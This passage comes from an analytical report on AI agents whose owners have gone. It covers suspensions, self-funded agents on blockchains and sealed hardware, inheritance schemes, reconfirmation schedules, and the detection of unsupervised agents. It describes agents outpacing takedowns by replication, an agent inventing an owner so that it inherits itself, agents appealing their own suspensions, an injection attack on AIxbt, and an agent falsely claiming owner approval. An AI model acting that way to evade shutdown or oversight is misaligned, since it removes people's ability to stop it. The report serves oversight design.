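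Providers can suspend large business customers too. Google lifted Railway's suspension nine minutes after the trouble started, but Railway needed about eight hours to restore its services fully. Railway said in its incident report, quoted in Birchtree's *Google suspended Railway's account, taking down their entire platform for hours* (2026), that Google contacted no individual customers beforehand, but TechRadar learned that Google had warned affected users about suspicious activity. Railway, which spends millions with Google, got a person's attention fairly quickly, but smaller customers may wait longer. Google says in its guidance that it will reply to appeals within two business days, but Khaled_m (2025), in *No response to an appeal for a suspension of project*, complained of hearing nothing for more than eight, during which they could not open the dashboard to fix the problem.

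A mistaken shutdown does less harm when the agent is abandoned, because there is no owner to wrong and nobody to appeal. But the platform doesn't know in advance which agents are abandoned, and other people may depend on them. If a company's invoice agent stops, the company's suppliers go unpaid whether or not the agent's owner is alive.

Appeals also help a platform learn what happened. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, over alleged child exploitation material, but hackers had taken over the accounts. She sent identity documents, complained to a regulator and wrote to Meta's staff on LinkedIn, and nothing worked until the Times intervened. If hackers had taken over an abandoned agent, nobody would have made that effort, and the platform's records would still list the agent or its dead owner as responsible.

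### When nobody appeals

If nobody appeals after a platform stops an agent, that is some evidence that the account has no active owner, because an active owner would have good reason to complain. Microsoft's engineers applied this idea to old servers whose owners they didn't know, turning the servers off and waiting to see if anyone complained. Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* reports that the engineers expected to retire a few servers but found that about 15% of all the machines were unused.

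The more reliably active owners respond, the more strongly silence suggests that an account has no active owner. Suppose a platform pauses 1,000 agents, and 200 of them have no active owner. If 90% of the other 800 owners respond within a month, 80 don't. The platform then has 280 silent accounts, of which 200, or 71%, have no active owner, compared with 20% of the original group. That increase justifies keeping the silent accounts' agents off while the platform looks for a relative or employer.

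If only 60% of active owners respond, 520 accounts are silent and just 38% of those are abandoned. People give up on appeals when they expect an automated refusal, as many of Meta's users now do. A bad appeals process is therefore unfair to active owners and makes it harder to identify the accounts whose owners are gone.

Some owners stay silent for other reasons. A spammer who loses a bot, for example, may register another. The test works best on agents that a platform pauses for neutral reasons, such as a missed confirmation, because their owners have nothing to hide.

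The person who complains about a paused agent may not be its owner. If the platform pauses the dead owner's invoice agent, the first complaint will probably come from a colleague in the accounts department. That complaint identifies someone who needs the agent and might take it over, but it doesn't show that the agent has an active owner.

The agent might also appeal. Google Cloud requires an appeal to explain what caused the problem, whether the behaviour was intentional and whether someone had compromised the project. An agent that reads its owner's mail and can still reach another model could answer all of these plausibly, even without knowing what its owner wanted. Google is expanding its use of text messages to verify people recovering suspended accounts, which is harder for an agent to get past if the phone number belongs to a person.

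## Agents that hold their own wallets and computing

A provider can shut down an agent only if it supplies something the agent needs. Some agents, mostly built by cryptocurrency developers, get their money and computing from systems with no account provider. These systems don't record who owns an agent, so no company can check whether the owner is still active, and in some cases nobody can switch the agent off.

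### Wallets without an owner of record

A crypto wallet is a pair of cryptographic keys. The public key determines the wallet's address, which works like an account number, and the private key signs payments. PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI* (2026) explains that the keys aren't tied to a human identity, so an agent can use them without a passport or a credit history. In a self-custody wallet, unlike in Coinbase's Agentic Wallets, the user holds the private key and no company acts as an intermediary.

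If an agent holds the only copy of its private key, the person who funded the wallet may still think of the money as theirs but can't move it. Nobody can reverse the agent's payments either. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) lists some large losses. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker slipped commands to another agent, AIxbt, and received ether worth $100,000. A bank could perhaps have recovered the money in both cases.

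### Programs that nobody can halt

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out under rules in its code. Thousands of computers run the same program, so it keeps running if one is switched off. Hu and Rong (2026) explain in *Sovereign Agents* that nobody can change or end a contract, including the person who deployed it, unless its code gives someone that power.

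Whether an agent can be stopped therefore depends partly on its design. An owner could put the agent's money in a contract that releases it only while a human signs a message every few months. This would require regular reconfirmation without relying on a platform, and it would still work after the owner's death as long as the agent couldn't sign the message itself. It would cover only the money in the contract.

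Tornado Cash, a service that pools cryptocurrency payments to hide who paid whom, shows what can happen without such a provision. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but its contracts kept processing transactions. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) uses the case to distinguish an accountability gap, where nobody can find a responsible person, from an incapacitation gap, where acting against that person wouldn't stop the system. Tornado Cash had only an incapacitation gap, since everyone knew who Pertsev was. MJ Rathbun's operator could have switched it off at any time, but nobody could find the operator, so that case involved only an accountability gap. An abandoned agent on a blockchain may well have both.

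Hu and Fangting recall that after a contract called The DAO went wrong in 2016, stopping it took a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network. Thousands of people are unlikely to coordinate a similar change to stop one forgotten trading agent.

### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected part of a computer chip. A program inside it runs in memory that the machine's administrator can't read or alter. The program can create a private key and never reveal it, even to the person who deployed the program. The chip also signs a statement of which code is running, so outsiders can check that nobody has swapped it. Networks such as Phala rent out this kind of hardware for cryptocurrency.

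In 2024, Nous Research and its partners gave an X bot called TEE_HEE control of its own account and crypto wallet. The password and wallet key existed only inside sealed hardware, so the developers couldn't post as the bot or spend its ether. They could still stop it by cutting power to the single machine it ran on, and they had programmed it to reveal its account details to them after seven days. The bot also depended on outside computing, because its language model ran through a commercial service called OpenRouter.

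Sealing also makes ambiguous activity harder to explain. The chip's signed statement can show that nobody has replaced the agent's code, which rules out one kind of hijacking. But someone can still manipulate the agent through the messages it reads, and an investigator or the owner's heirs may be unable to open its memory to check whether this happened.

### What Spore.fun's agents did

The best-documented attempt to combine all this is Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the Phala team launched on 25 December 2024 as an experiment in artificial evolution. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studied it using blockchain records, 17,214 posts by the original agent and two interviews with core developers.

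Each agent ran in sealed hardware, issued a memecoin (a cryptocurrency bought mostly as a joke or a gamble), promoted it on X and paid for computing from its funds. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent created offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent whose coin did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, had to delete itself and leave its remaining money to a common fund.

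The project's motto was that only AI may create AI, though people had made its original agent. That agent had two child agents, Adam and Eve, followed by generations of six, four and one. By 18 May 2025, none of these 13 descendants was still running. The original agent was, and it had about $114,000 in its wallet, enough to run the $8-a-day agent from the earlier examples for 39 years.

People also did a lot to keep the experiment going. Automated traders bought up new coins the moment they appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers, and the developers twice changed how agents launched coins. Strangers found that they could get an agent to repeat an insult by repeating it themselves until it entered the agent's memory.

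The agents Adam and Eve had identical code, but within two weeks they gave opposite answers when a developer suggested letting people help design their offspring. Eve supported the idea, while Adam called for "no human-interaction features". Hu and Rong attribute the difference to chance and to the different conversations in each agent's memory, and they caution against reading it as intent. An abandoned agent's behaviour can therefore change a lot without a hijacker, a new instruction or any change to its code, which makes it harder to explain.

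Accounts differ on whether anyone could stop these agents. According to the 2025 study, the developers could end any agent at will with a kill switch. Hu and Rong write in both of their 2026 papers that even the deployers couldn't terminate one. The 2025 study is the better evidence because it draws on interviews with the people who built the system, and *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* cites it as its source. The developers may have removed the switch later, but the agents in the study seem to have had one.

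Spore.fun shows that agents can raise money from speculators, pay for their own computing and start new agents without a person approving each step. But its developers were watching and repairing it throughout, so it isn't evidence that an agent can outlive its owner.

### Whether an agent could earn its living

Much of the rest is still speculation. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that earns enough to cover its own costs, copies itself to new machines and adapts when companies try to stop it. In April they wrote that no complete example existed, and that most of the partial ones depended on issuing memecoins for income, which one platform could end by changing its rules.

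An agent pays its own way, in their account, when its expected income at least covers its models, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. That is the point at which the runway formula no longer gives an end date. Even then, a host can stop the agent by shutting down its machine, however much money it has. To survive that, the agent would need to keep starting copies faster than hosts remove them:

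λ_spawn > λ_takedown

If hosts remove two copies of an agent a week and the agent starts three, the number of copies grows by one a week. This growth is less certain if hosts share information, because they could then remove many copies on the same day.

Qu and colleagues doubt that agents can earn enough yet, partly because the best agent in the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test, completed only 2.5% of the test's freelance projects. But they point out that an agent needs to make a profit only in a narrow line of work, or only some of the time. They expect more kinds of work to become profitable as models become more efficient and computing gets cheaper.

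### A fictional standard for inheriting agents

*Agent Inheritance Protocol*, an August 2026 paper by Hu and Fangting, assumes that agents will hold their own wallets and computing, and asks what should happen when their owners die. The paper is design fiction in which Hu and Fangting invented a technical standard for the Ethereum blockchain, dated 20 February 2035, and then looked for ways to defeat it, playing both sides with the help of language models. No blockchain uses the standard, and the dead owners and stolen agents are imaginary, so the paper's conclusions are arguments rather than observations.

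It starts from the idea that an agent on a blockchain can run out of money but can't be permanently shut down, since anyone can pay to restart it later.

This is accurate for a smart contract, whose code and records stay on the blockchain, but less accurate for an agent whose program and memory are stored on a rented machine, because the host will eventually delete them if nobody pays. Spore.fun, which Hu and Fangting cite as a real precedent, required its failed agents to delete themselves.

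They see three options for an agent whose owner has died: end it, free it or let someone inherit it. They rule out ending it because the infrastructure has no off switch, and they reject freeing it because nobody would answer for what it did. The fictional standard therefore requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir, and it works like this:

1. The owner names an heir and can change the choice at any time.
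2. When a registry records the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent.
3. If the heir doesn't claim it, verified humans vote on a new owner.
4. If too few people vote, the agent passes into common ownership.

ERC-7878, an Ethereum proposal, lets people write a will for their digital tokens and appoint executors, who pass the tokens on after announcing the death and waiting for a set period. Unlike the tokens, an agent would keep trading while its owner's heirs settled the estate.

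The standard needs a way to verify that the owner is dead and that the heir is human. Someone could fake a death to take a living owner's agents, or conceal one to keep control of them. Automatic inheritance might even give someone a reason to want the owner dead. Hu and Fangting respond by requiring several independent witnesses, delaying each transfer and letting a supposedly dead owner object by proving that they are alive. Each safeguard brings back something like the notaries and courts that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary.

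In the final round, the agent invents a human owner, names one of its own wallets as the heir, and so inherits itself. The records are all in order, but nobody can meet the owner. Hu and Fangting conclude that the contest never ends, because every fix relies on a stronger proof of personhood, and each proof fails once an agent can pass it.

That seems right for checks that people complete online. A court that required the heir to appear in person would be harder to fool, but it would be slower and would have to decide which country's law applied.

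The standard also has more ordinary weaknesses. Compliance is voluntary on an open blockchain, so a deployer could ignore the standard. Its triggers are the owner's death, the loss of the keys and the collapse of a DAO, so it doesn't cover a hobbyist who loses interest. Hu and Fangting don't say what happens if the heir doesn't want the agent. An heir who accepts may know as little about the agent as a manager who inherits a former employee's agents.

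### Legal positions on ownerless agents

Lawyers and researchers have proposed ways to hold someone responsible for an agent without relying on the blockchain. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) proposes using existing property law. If an agent can be traced to its creator, that person would own it and take on the taxes and responsibility that come with ownership. If the agent runs in the cloud and nobody can trace it, the first person to gain access and take custody would become the owner. The government or a charity could offer a bounty for agents that nobody would otherwise want.

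Fagan worries mainly that untraceable agents would escape tax and undercut businesses that pay it. His rule for traceable agents is sensible and needs no new institutions. Giving untraceable agents to whoever takes them first is riskier, because it could reward people for hijacking agents whose owners are merely hard to find. It also can't work if sealed hardware prevents anyone from taking control.

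Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue that requiring an agent to have an owner isn't enough, because the owner may die or hide. They think some agents will need their own legal status so that a court can act against them directly. They compare this to maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim if the owner doesn't appear. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. A ship doesn't have to be conscious to be treated this way, and they don't think an agent would have to be either.

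Legal status would help someone harmed by an ownerless agent if a court could reach the agent. A ship must eventually enter a port, where a court can reach it, but an agent in sealed hardware with its own private key may never come within a court's reach. Legal status could therefore close the accountability gap but leave the incapacitation gap open.

Qu and colleagues worry that full legal personhood would let people shift blame onto their software. They would give an agent only enough legal status for a court to fine it or freeze its assets. The people who deployed it or profited from it would remain liable too. If the owner has died, that might mean a claim against the estate.

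In *on the loose* (Hyperdimensional, 2026), Dean Ball opposes a complete ban on ownerless agents because it would push the lawful ones towards crime. He would give each agent a permanent identifier, blacklist agents that break the law, and freeze their assets. Like Leibo and colleagues' proposal, this works only where somebody can refuse to serve the agent or can take its money.

### Where these agents still meet companies

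Most agents with their own wallets still use ordinary companies for something:

| Company | What it can do | What limits its control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crypto exchange | Freeze funds it holds and refuse to change cryptocurrency into ordinary money | An agent that earns and spends only cryptocurrency may not need an exchange |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze its own coins in the agent's wallet | The agent can hold other currencies |
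| Model provider | Refuse the agent's requests | The agent may be able to use another model |
| Social platform | Suspend the agent's profile | The agent keeps running and can spend its savings |
| Website front end | Stop offering access to the agent's smart contract | People can still use the contract directly |

Most people use a smart contract through an ordinary website, called a front end. The Tornado Cash case suggests that intermediaries such as the companies running these sites have considerable influence even when they can't stop the code. According to *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, sanctions sharply reduced the service's use because intermediaries complied, although the contracts stayed in place. An agent under similar pressure could lose most of its customers and the income they bring.

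Exchanges and stablecoin issuers have less control over an agent that avoids them. Marino and Juels note that some exchanges check their customers poorly or operate in countries with little regulation, and that criminals still use stablecoins even though issuers can freeze the coins. An abandoned agent with no reason to hide is easier to catch, because it will probably keep using the exchange and currency its owner chose.

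Social platforms matter most to agents whose income depends on public attention. Spore.fun's agents found buyers for their coins through X, which limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day and requires a verified phone number from those that use its developer interface. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became famous after the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin, also relied on an X account. According to Nous Research, its operators copied and pasted its posts by hand, so it was less independent than its reputation suggests. Suspending such an account could end an agent's income, but an agent with $114,000 saved might run for years after a suspension.

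A model provider has more direct control, because an agent can't decide what to do next without a model. When a provider retires an old model, any abandoned agent that can call only that model will stop, even if nobody at the provider has noticed the agent or its missing owner. Model retirement may be one of the more dependable limits on abandoned agents, though it could take years and won't stop agents that can switch models.

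Running a downloaded model on owned hardware removes this point of control. Hu and Rong give the example of a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, running a compressed model with 27 billion parameters. But the computer sits in someone's home and uses their electricity, so if the owner dies, relatives clearing the house will probably unplug it without knowing what it was doing.

An agent is harder to stop if it runs a downloaded model on sealed machines that it rents with cryptocurrency. The suppliers can't see what they are hosting. They can still switch off their own machines, but they have no particular reason to while the agent pays.

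## Which controls would stop an abandoned agent in time

Suppose an agent with a balance of $600 runs on a rented machine. It costs $8 a day, earns $3 a day and posts every day from a correctly labelled account. Its owner last checks on it on day 0 and dies that night. On day 40 the agent starts writing to strangers about things unrelated to its job, and outsiders can't tell why.

To be in time, a control has to stop the agent before day 40. With the settings below, none does.

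| Control | Setting | When it stops the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated-account label | Correct, with a link to the owner's account | Never |
| Identity check | The owner passed it at sign-up | Never |
| Monthly spending cap | $300 | Never |
| Dormancy rule | 90 days without activity | Never |
| Reconfirmation | Every 90 days, with 14 days' grace | Day 74 |
| Lifetime spending cap | $600 of gross spending, counted from day 0 | Day 75 |
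| No control | The money runs out | Day 120 |

The label and the identity check record who the owner was but don't stop the agent. The agent spends $240 in a 30-day month, so it stays under the monthly cap, and it posts daily, so it is never idle for 90 days. The owner last answered a confirmation request 30 days before leaving, so the next request goes out on day 60, and the agent can run until the grace period ends on day 74. Using all the controls together wouldn't stop it any sooner.

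The table omits provider shutdowns and liveness checks because neither follows a schedule and the agent is unlikely to trigger either before day 40.

Two of the dates depend partly on luck. If the owner had renewed the lifetime cap 40 days before leaving, only $280 of it would have remained on day 0, and the agent would have stopped on day 35.

### How often a platform would have to ask

Let T be the number of days between confirmation requests, g the grace period, and s the number of days between the owner's last answer and their departure. The agent then stops on day

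T − s + g

In the example this is 90 − 30 + 14 = 74. The worst case is an owner who answers a request and leaves the same day, so that s is 0. To be certain of stopping the agent before trouble starts on day d, a platform therefore needs

T + g < d

Here d is 40, so the interval and the grace period must total less than 40 days. A request every 30 days with 7 days' grace meets the condition, because the agent stops by day 37.

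A slower schedule can still succeed if the owner leaves late in the interval. If owners are equally likely to leave at any point in the interval T and the grace period g is shorter than d, the chance of success is (d − g) ÷ T, capped at 100%.

| Interval | Grace period | Latest possible pause | Chance of a pause before day 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 7 days | Day 37 | 100% |
| 60 days | 29 days | Day 89 | 18% |
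| 90 days | 14 days | Day 104 | 29% |
| 180 days | 14 days | Day 194 | 14% |

The 90-day schedule is more likely than the 60-day one to stop the agent in time, even though its checks are less frequent, because its grace period is shorter. A platform that needs to stop agents by a deadline should therefore shorten the grace period first.

The same calculation applies to a spending cap that a person has to renew, except that there is no grace period. An agent that spends $8 a day would use up any cap below $320 in less than 40 days. The rainfall agent spends ten cents a day, so it would need a cap below $4 to stop within the same time.

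The 40-day figure is invented, and real trouble may come within hours, as it did with MJ Rathbun. Regular requests are better suited to slow failures, such as instructions that gradually stop fitting the job. For sudden failures, a platform could send an extra request as soon as it detects something odd. If the owner had two days to respond and didn't, a request sent on day 40 would lead the platform to pause the example agent on day 42. That is too late to prevent the first messages, but 32 days earlier than under the 90-day schedule.

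### How many pauses would be mistakes

Suppose a platform has 100,000 agent accounts and 1% of them are abandoned. The platform sends every owner a request, and 5% of the owners who are still present miss it.

- 1,000 abandoned agents get no answer, and the platform pauses them correctly.
- 99,000 agents have a present owner. 5% of these owners miss the request, so the platform pauses 4,950 agents by mistake.

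Only 1,000 of the 5,950 pauses (17%) are correct. Most of the mistakes happen because there are so many owners who are present, even though each is quite reliable.

Later rounds would be less accurate because the first one clears the backlog of abandoned agents. If another 1,000 owners leave over the following year, each monthly round would pause about 83 abandoned agents and nearly 5,000 whose owners are still present, so fewer than 2% of the pauses would be correct. A present owner who misses 5% of monthly requests at random would have a 46% chance of at least one mistaken pause in a year.

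Both percentages are assumptions. If 5% of the accounts were abandoned instead of 1%, the first round would pause 5,000 accounts correctly and 4,750 by mistake, so 51% of the pauses would be correct. Nobody seems to have measured the true share. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) followed Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, for 40 days. Of the 53,809 agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had gone silent more than two days before the end of that period. Most neglected agents there may therefore stop running, but some of the silent ones could have had a slower schedule. The study doesn't show how many of the other 3,918 still had an owner.

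The 5% could easily be too low. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) invited 285 owners of Moltbook agents to take a short survey for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* and got 53 usable responses (18.6%). Owners had nothing to lose by ignoring researchers who offered a $5 gift card, so a platform that threatened to pause the agent would surely get more responses. Some contact details had also stopped working. In August, the team looked up the X accounts of 1,494 owners whose agents had been active in the twelve weeks before a mid-June data collection. X had no live account for 213 of them (14%), because the account had been suspended, renamed or deleted. Some of those owners were probably still on X under another name.

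### Asking only when the agent is busy and the owner is quiet

A platform could send requests only to owners who haven't logged in for 30 days and whose agents are still active. It can skip owners who have logged in recently, and agents that have stopped are less urgent.

Suppose 80% of the 99,000 present owners have logged in during that time. The platform then writes to the other 19,800 and to the 1,000 owners who have gone. That cuts the requests from 100,000 to 20,800, and further if some of the agents are idle. The effect on mistakes depends on how often these quiet owners miss a request:

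| Quiet owners who miss the request | Correct pauses | Mistaken pauses | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |
| 15% | 1,000 | 2,970 | 25% |
| 25% | 1,000 | 4,950 | 17% |

The last row assumes that every owner who would miss a request also rarely logs in, so the filter spares the other owners some email but leads to as many mistaken pauses as asking everyone. The real number of mistaken pauses is probably between those in the first and last rows, since people who ignore an account are likely to ignore messages about it too. A platform could find out by sending requests for a few months without pausing any accounts.

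The filter needs four kinds of data:

- The date of the owner's last login, counting only logins that the agent can't make itself.
- The date of the agent's last action, which the platform must record separately.
- A link between the agent's account and the owner's.
- A way to reach the owner that doesn't go through a mailbox the agent manages.

X can link a properly declared bot to the account that manages it, because the bot names that account. A model provider can tell website logins from API-key requests, though an agent that controls the owner's browser could make them harder to distinguish. A platform where the owner and the agent share one login can't separate the owner's activity from the agent's.

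The platform also has to run the check every day. If the example agent's owner last logged in on day 0, a platform that checks daily sends the request on day 30 and pauses the agent on day 37. A platform that checks monthly might check on day 29, one day too early to send the request, and not again until day 59. It would then pause the agent on day 66.

### Rules that already combine these signals

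Google Cloud comes closest to a rule of this kind. According to Google Cloud's *Unattended project recommender*, the company looks for projects that are busy although none of their owners is. If every owner has been inactive on a busy project for 90 days or has left the company, Google recommends assigning a new one. (Google's "unattended" covers idle projects as well as ownerless ones.)

Google judges how busy a project is from its API requests, network traffic, running machines, storage and billable services. It counts human owners' activity separately from that of service accounts, which are logins for software. An agent with its own service account therefore can't make its owner look active, but one that uses the owner's login might.

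The recommender thus considers both whether a project's owner is missing and whether the project is active, and it treats spending only as one sign of use. It would be too late for the example agent, because the owner would not reach 90 days of inactivity until day 90. Google also only recommends action, so the agent keeps running until an administrator responds. A hobbyist's project may have no administrator other than the dead owner, which would leave nobody able to see the recommendation.

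A cheap agent might not count as busy. In an organisation with more than 50 projects, Google classes the least active tenth as unattended, and it recommends deleting a little-used project if nobody has used its login tokens for 180 days. At a large company, an agent that costs $8 a day could fall into the least active tenth. But it would have done so while its owner was alive too, so the recommendation would not show whether the owner had died.

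Google built Unattended Project Recommender after finding forgotten projects of its own. In *Introducing Unattended Project Recommender*, Melnyk and Inamov (2021) explain that Google's security team had trouble telling an abandoned project from one meant to have little activity, such as one that only holds a login token. They quote a security officer at the sports retailer Decathlon, who reported deleting 775 projects without a complaint. This is encouraging, but it comes from a product announcement, and Google's advice to delete is for little-used projects, while a busy project is more likely to have people who depend on it. Google gives no figure for how often its recommendations are wrong.

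Microsoft has similar controls in separate rules. Its *Implement governance across the agent lifecycle* lists rules that expire inactive agents, flag ownerless ones and block risky ones. The company's roadmap entry, *Admins will be able to define rules to automate agent lifecycle management* (2025), marks these rules as launched in May and describes an option for administrators to have ownerless agents reassigned to a manager automatically.

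The inactivity rule would never apply to the example agent. The rule for ownerless agents would presumably not apply until someone removed the dead owner from the record. The strange messages might trigger the risk rule, but not before day 40. Microsoft presents these as separate scenarios. None covers an agent that stays busy while its owner is silent, and none involves spending.

No platform therefore seems to combine a missing owner, activity and spending in one rule that stops an agent. A rule that would stop the example agent on day 37 is short enough to write out:

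pause if (agent active in the last 7 days) ∧ (owner absent for 30 days) ∧ (no answer within 7 days)

Spending would be more useful as a way to set the interval than as a fourth condition, because a rule that required high spending would miss the example agent.

### Whether posting times reveal a missing owner

A platform without good login records could try to identify unsupervised agents from the timing of their activity. Several studies of Moltbook have used similar methods, which can show that an account is automated but not whether a human still monitors it.

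The main attempt is by Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*. Li reasoned that an agent working from a timer posts at even intervals, while a person who prompts it by hand makes the intervals uneven. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. An agent with three one-hour gaps followed by a 13-hour gap has the same average gap but scores above 1. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced.

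Over two weeks, 9,838 agents posted at least five times, the minimum for a score. Li classed 15.3% of them as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and 29.9% as in between. The other 82% of agents posted too little to classify. The study's length also affected the results, because some agents that looked regular over ten days no longer did over fourteen.

Li had no list of agents known to be autonomous or human-prompted, so the study can't give an error rate. Its main check uses the shutdown of Moltbook after the Wiz security breach, when the site reset every agent's credentials and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, and concludes that human-influenced agents came back first. Elsewhere Li contradicts this by writing that scheduled agents returned first, without any manual work.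 Li also gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure and says that errors may remain.

The reset may also have worked, by accident, as a reconfirmation check. If every agent needed a person to reconnect it, an abandoned one couldn't have returned. Of the 629 agents that Li first classed as autonomous, 474 posted nothing in the later part of the study, and Li suspects that many were abandoned experiments. The reset may have stopped some of them, but others could have stopped for unrelated reasons.

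Even a perfectly punctual timer can produce uneven posts, because an agent may wake up and decide not to write anything. If it posts on a random share p of the occasions when it wakes, its score is

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts half the time scores 0.71, which puts it in Li's middle group without any human involvement. To count as autonomous, it would have to post more than 75% of the time. Skipping posts at random can't push the score above 1, but other ordinary events can. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists some, including replies to mentions, retries after a rate limit, a laptop shutting down and a user running out of credit. It concludes that regular timing can establish that an account is automated, but irregular timing is only weak evidence that a human is involved.

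An experiment in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) supports this. The researchers scheduled their agents to visit Moltbook every 20 minutes for a week, or 504 sessions each, but the agents completed about 400. When server or rate limits interrupted a session, the researchers restarted it by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. An outsider might have read the resulting gaps as a sign that humans were prompting the agents, though the researchers were only restarting them.

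The most active accounts are the clearest counterexample. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the gaps between all posts and comments by the 100 busiest agents still running at the end of their study, and the gaps were irregular for 99 of them. These agents were clearly automated, since they acted in rapid bursts separated by pauses. One performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Li had excluded comments partly to avoid this problem, so the two results don't conflict directly, but a platform that applied Li's thresholds to all activity would misclassify the busiest bots.

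Lai and colleagues used a more forgiving test. They took the logarithm of each gap and measured how far a typical gap was from the median, so a few long interruptions made little difference. Of 38,199 agents that had passed their checks on age, silence and volume, 30,076 (79%) counted as regular. The test is quite loose. If the logarithm is natural, an agent with a median gap of four hours passes as long as half its gaps fall between about one and a half and eleven hours, which some people who post by hand would manage.

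Their survey also shows why regular timing is poor evidence of neglect. The respondents' agents had all passed the test, yet about two thirds of the respondents said they changed their agent's set-up at least weekly. The survey covered only agents with distinctive output, whose owners may be unusually keen. Still, a person can read an agent's posts every day and rewrite its instructions every week without changing when it posts.

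Asking the agent about its supervision may not help either. One agent in the study wrote that it couldn't post replies without its owner's approval, but the owner told Lai and colleagues that there was no approval step and that the agent posted automatically every three hours.

The time of day when an agent is active is no more reliable. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that none of the 20 most active agents in its Moltbook data spread its activity evenly over 24 hours, and some did nearly everything within two to six hours. An owner's working day could produce this pattern, but so could a timer or a computer that somebody switches off at night. An agent that answers people can also follow their daily routine. Shambaugh plotted MJ Rathbun's activity by hour and thought the pattern mostly reflected when American users were awake, because so much of the activity was a response to them.

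An agent's writing may be just as misleading. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' posts on X and found that agents resembled their own owners in topics, values, emotion and style. They think this comes largely from material that builds up as owners use their agents. An agent that keeps this material could go on sounding like its owner long after the owner has died.

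People can also fake timing. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. They rated continuous activity at an inhuman pace as a low-value signal because it is easy to mimic. A hijacker wouldn't need to fake an agent's timing, since the agent's own scheduler would keep it on the same schedule.

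A change in one agent's timing might be more informative than a comparison between agents. If an owner used to send a few extra prompts each week and then stops, the agent's posts should become more regular. The platform could then send a confirmation request early. This method is untested, and it wouldn't work for the hydrologist's rainfall agent, which never received extra prompts.

A platform could measure the error rate of any such signal by sending confirmation requests to a random sample of owners, then comparing the timing of agents whose owners replied with the timing of those whose owners didn't. The sample would have to be large. If 1% of agents are abandoned and about 5% of active owners miss the message, 10,000 requests would go unanswered for about 100 abandoned agents and roughly 500 agents with active owners.
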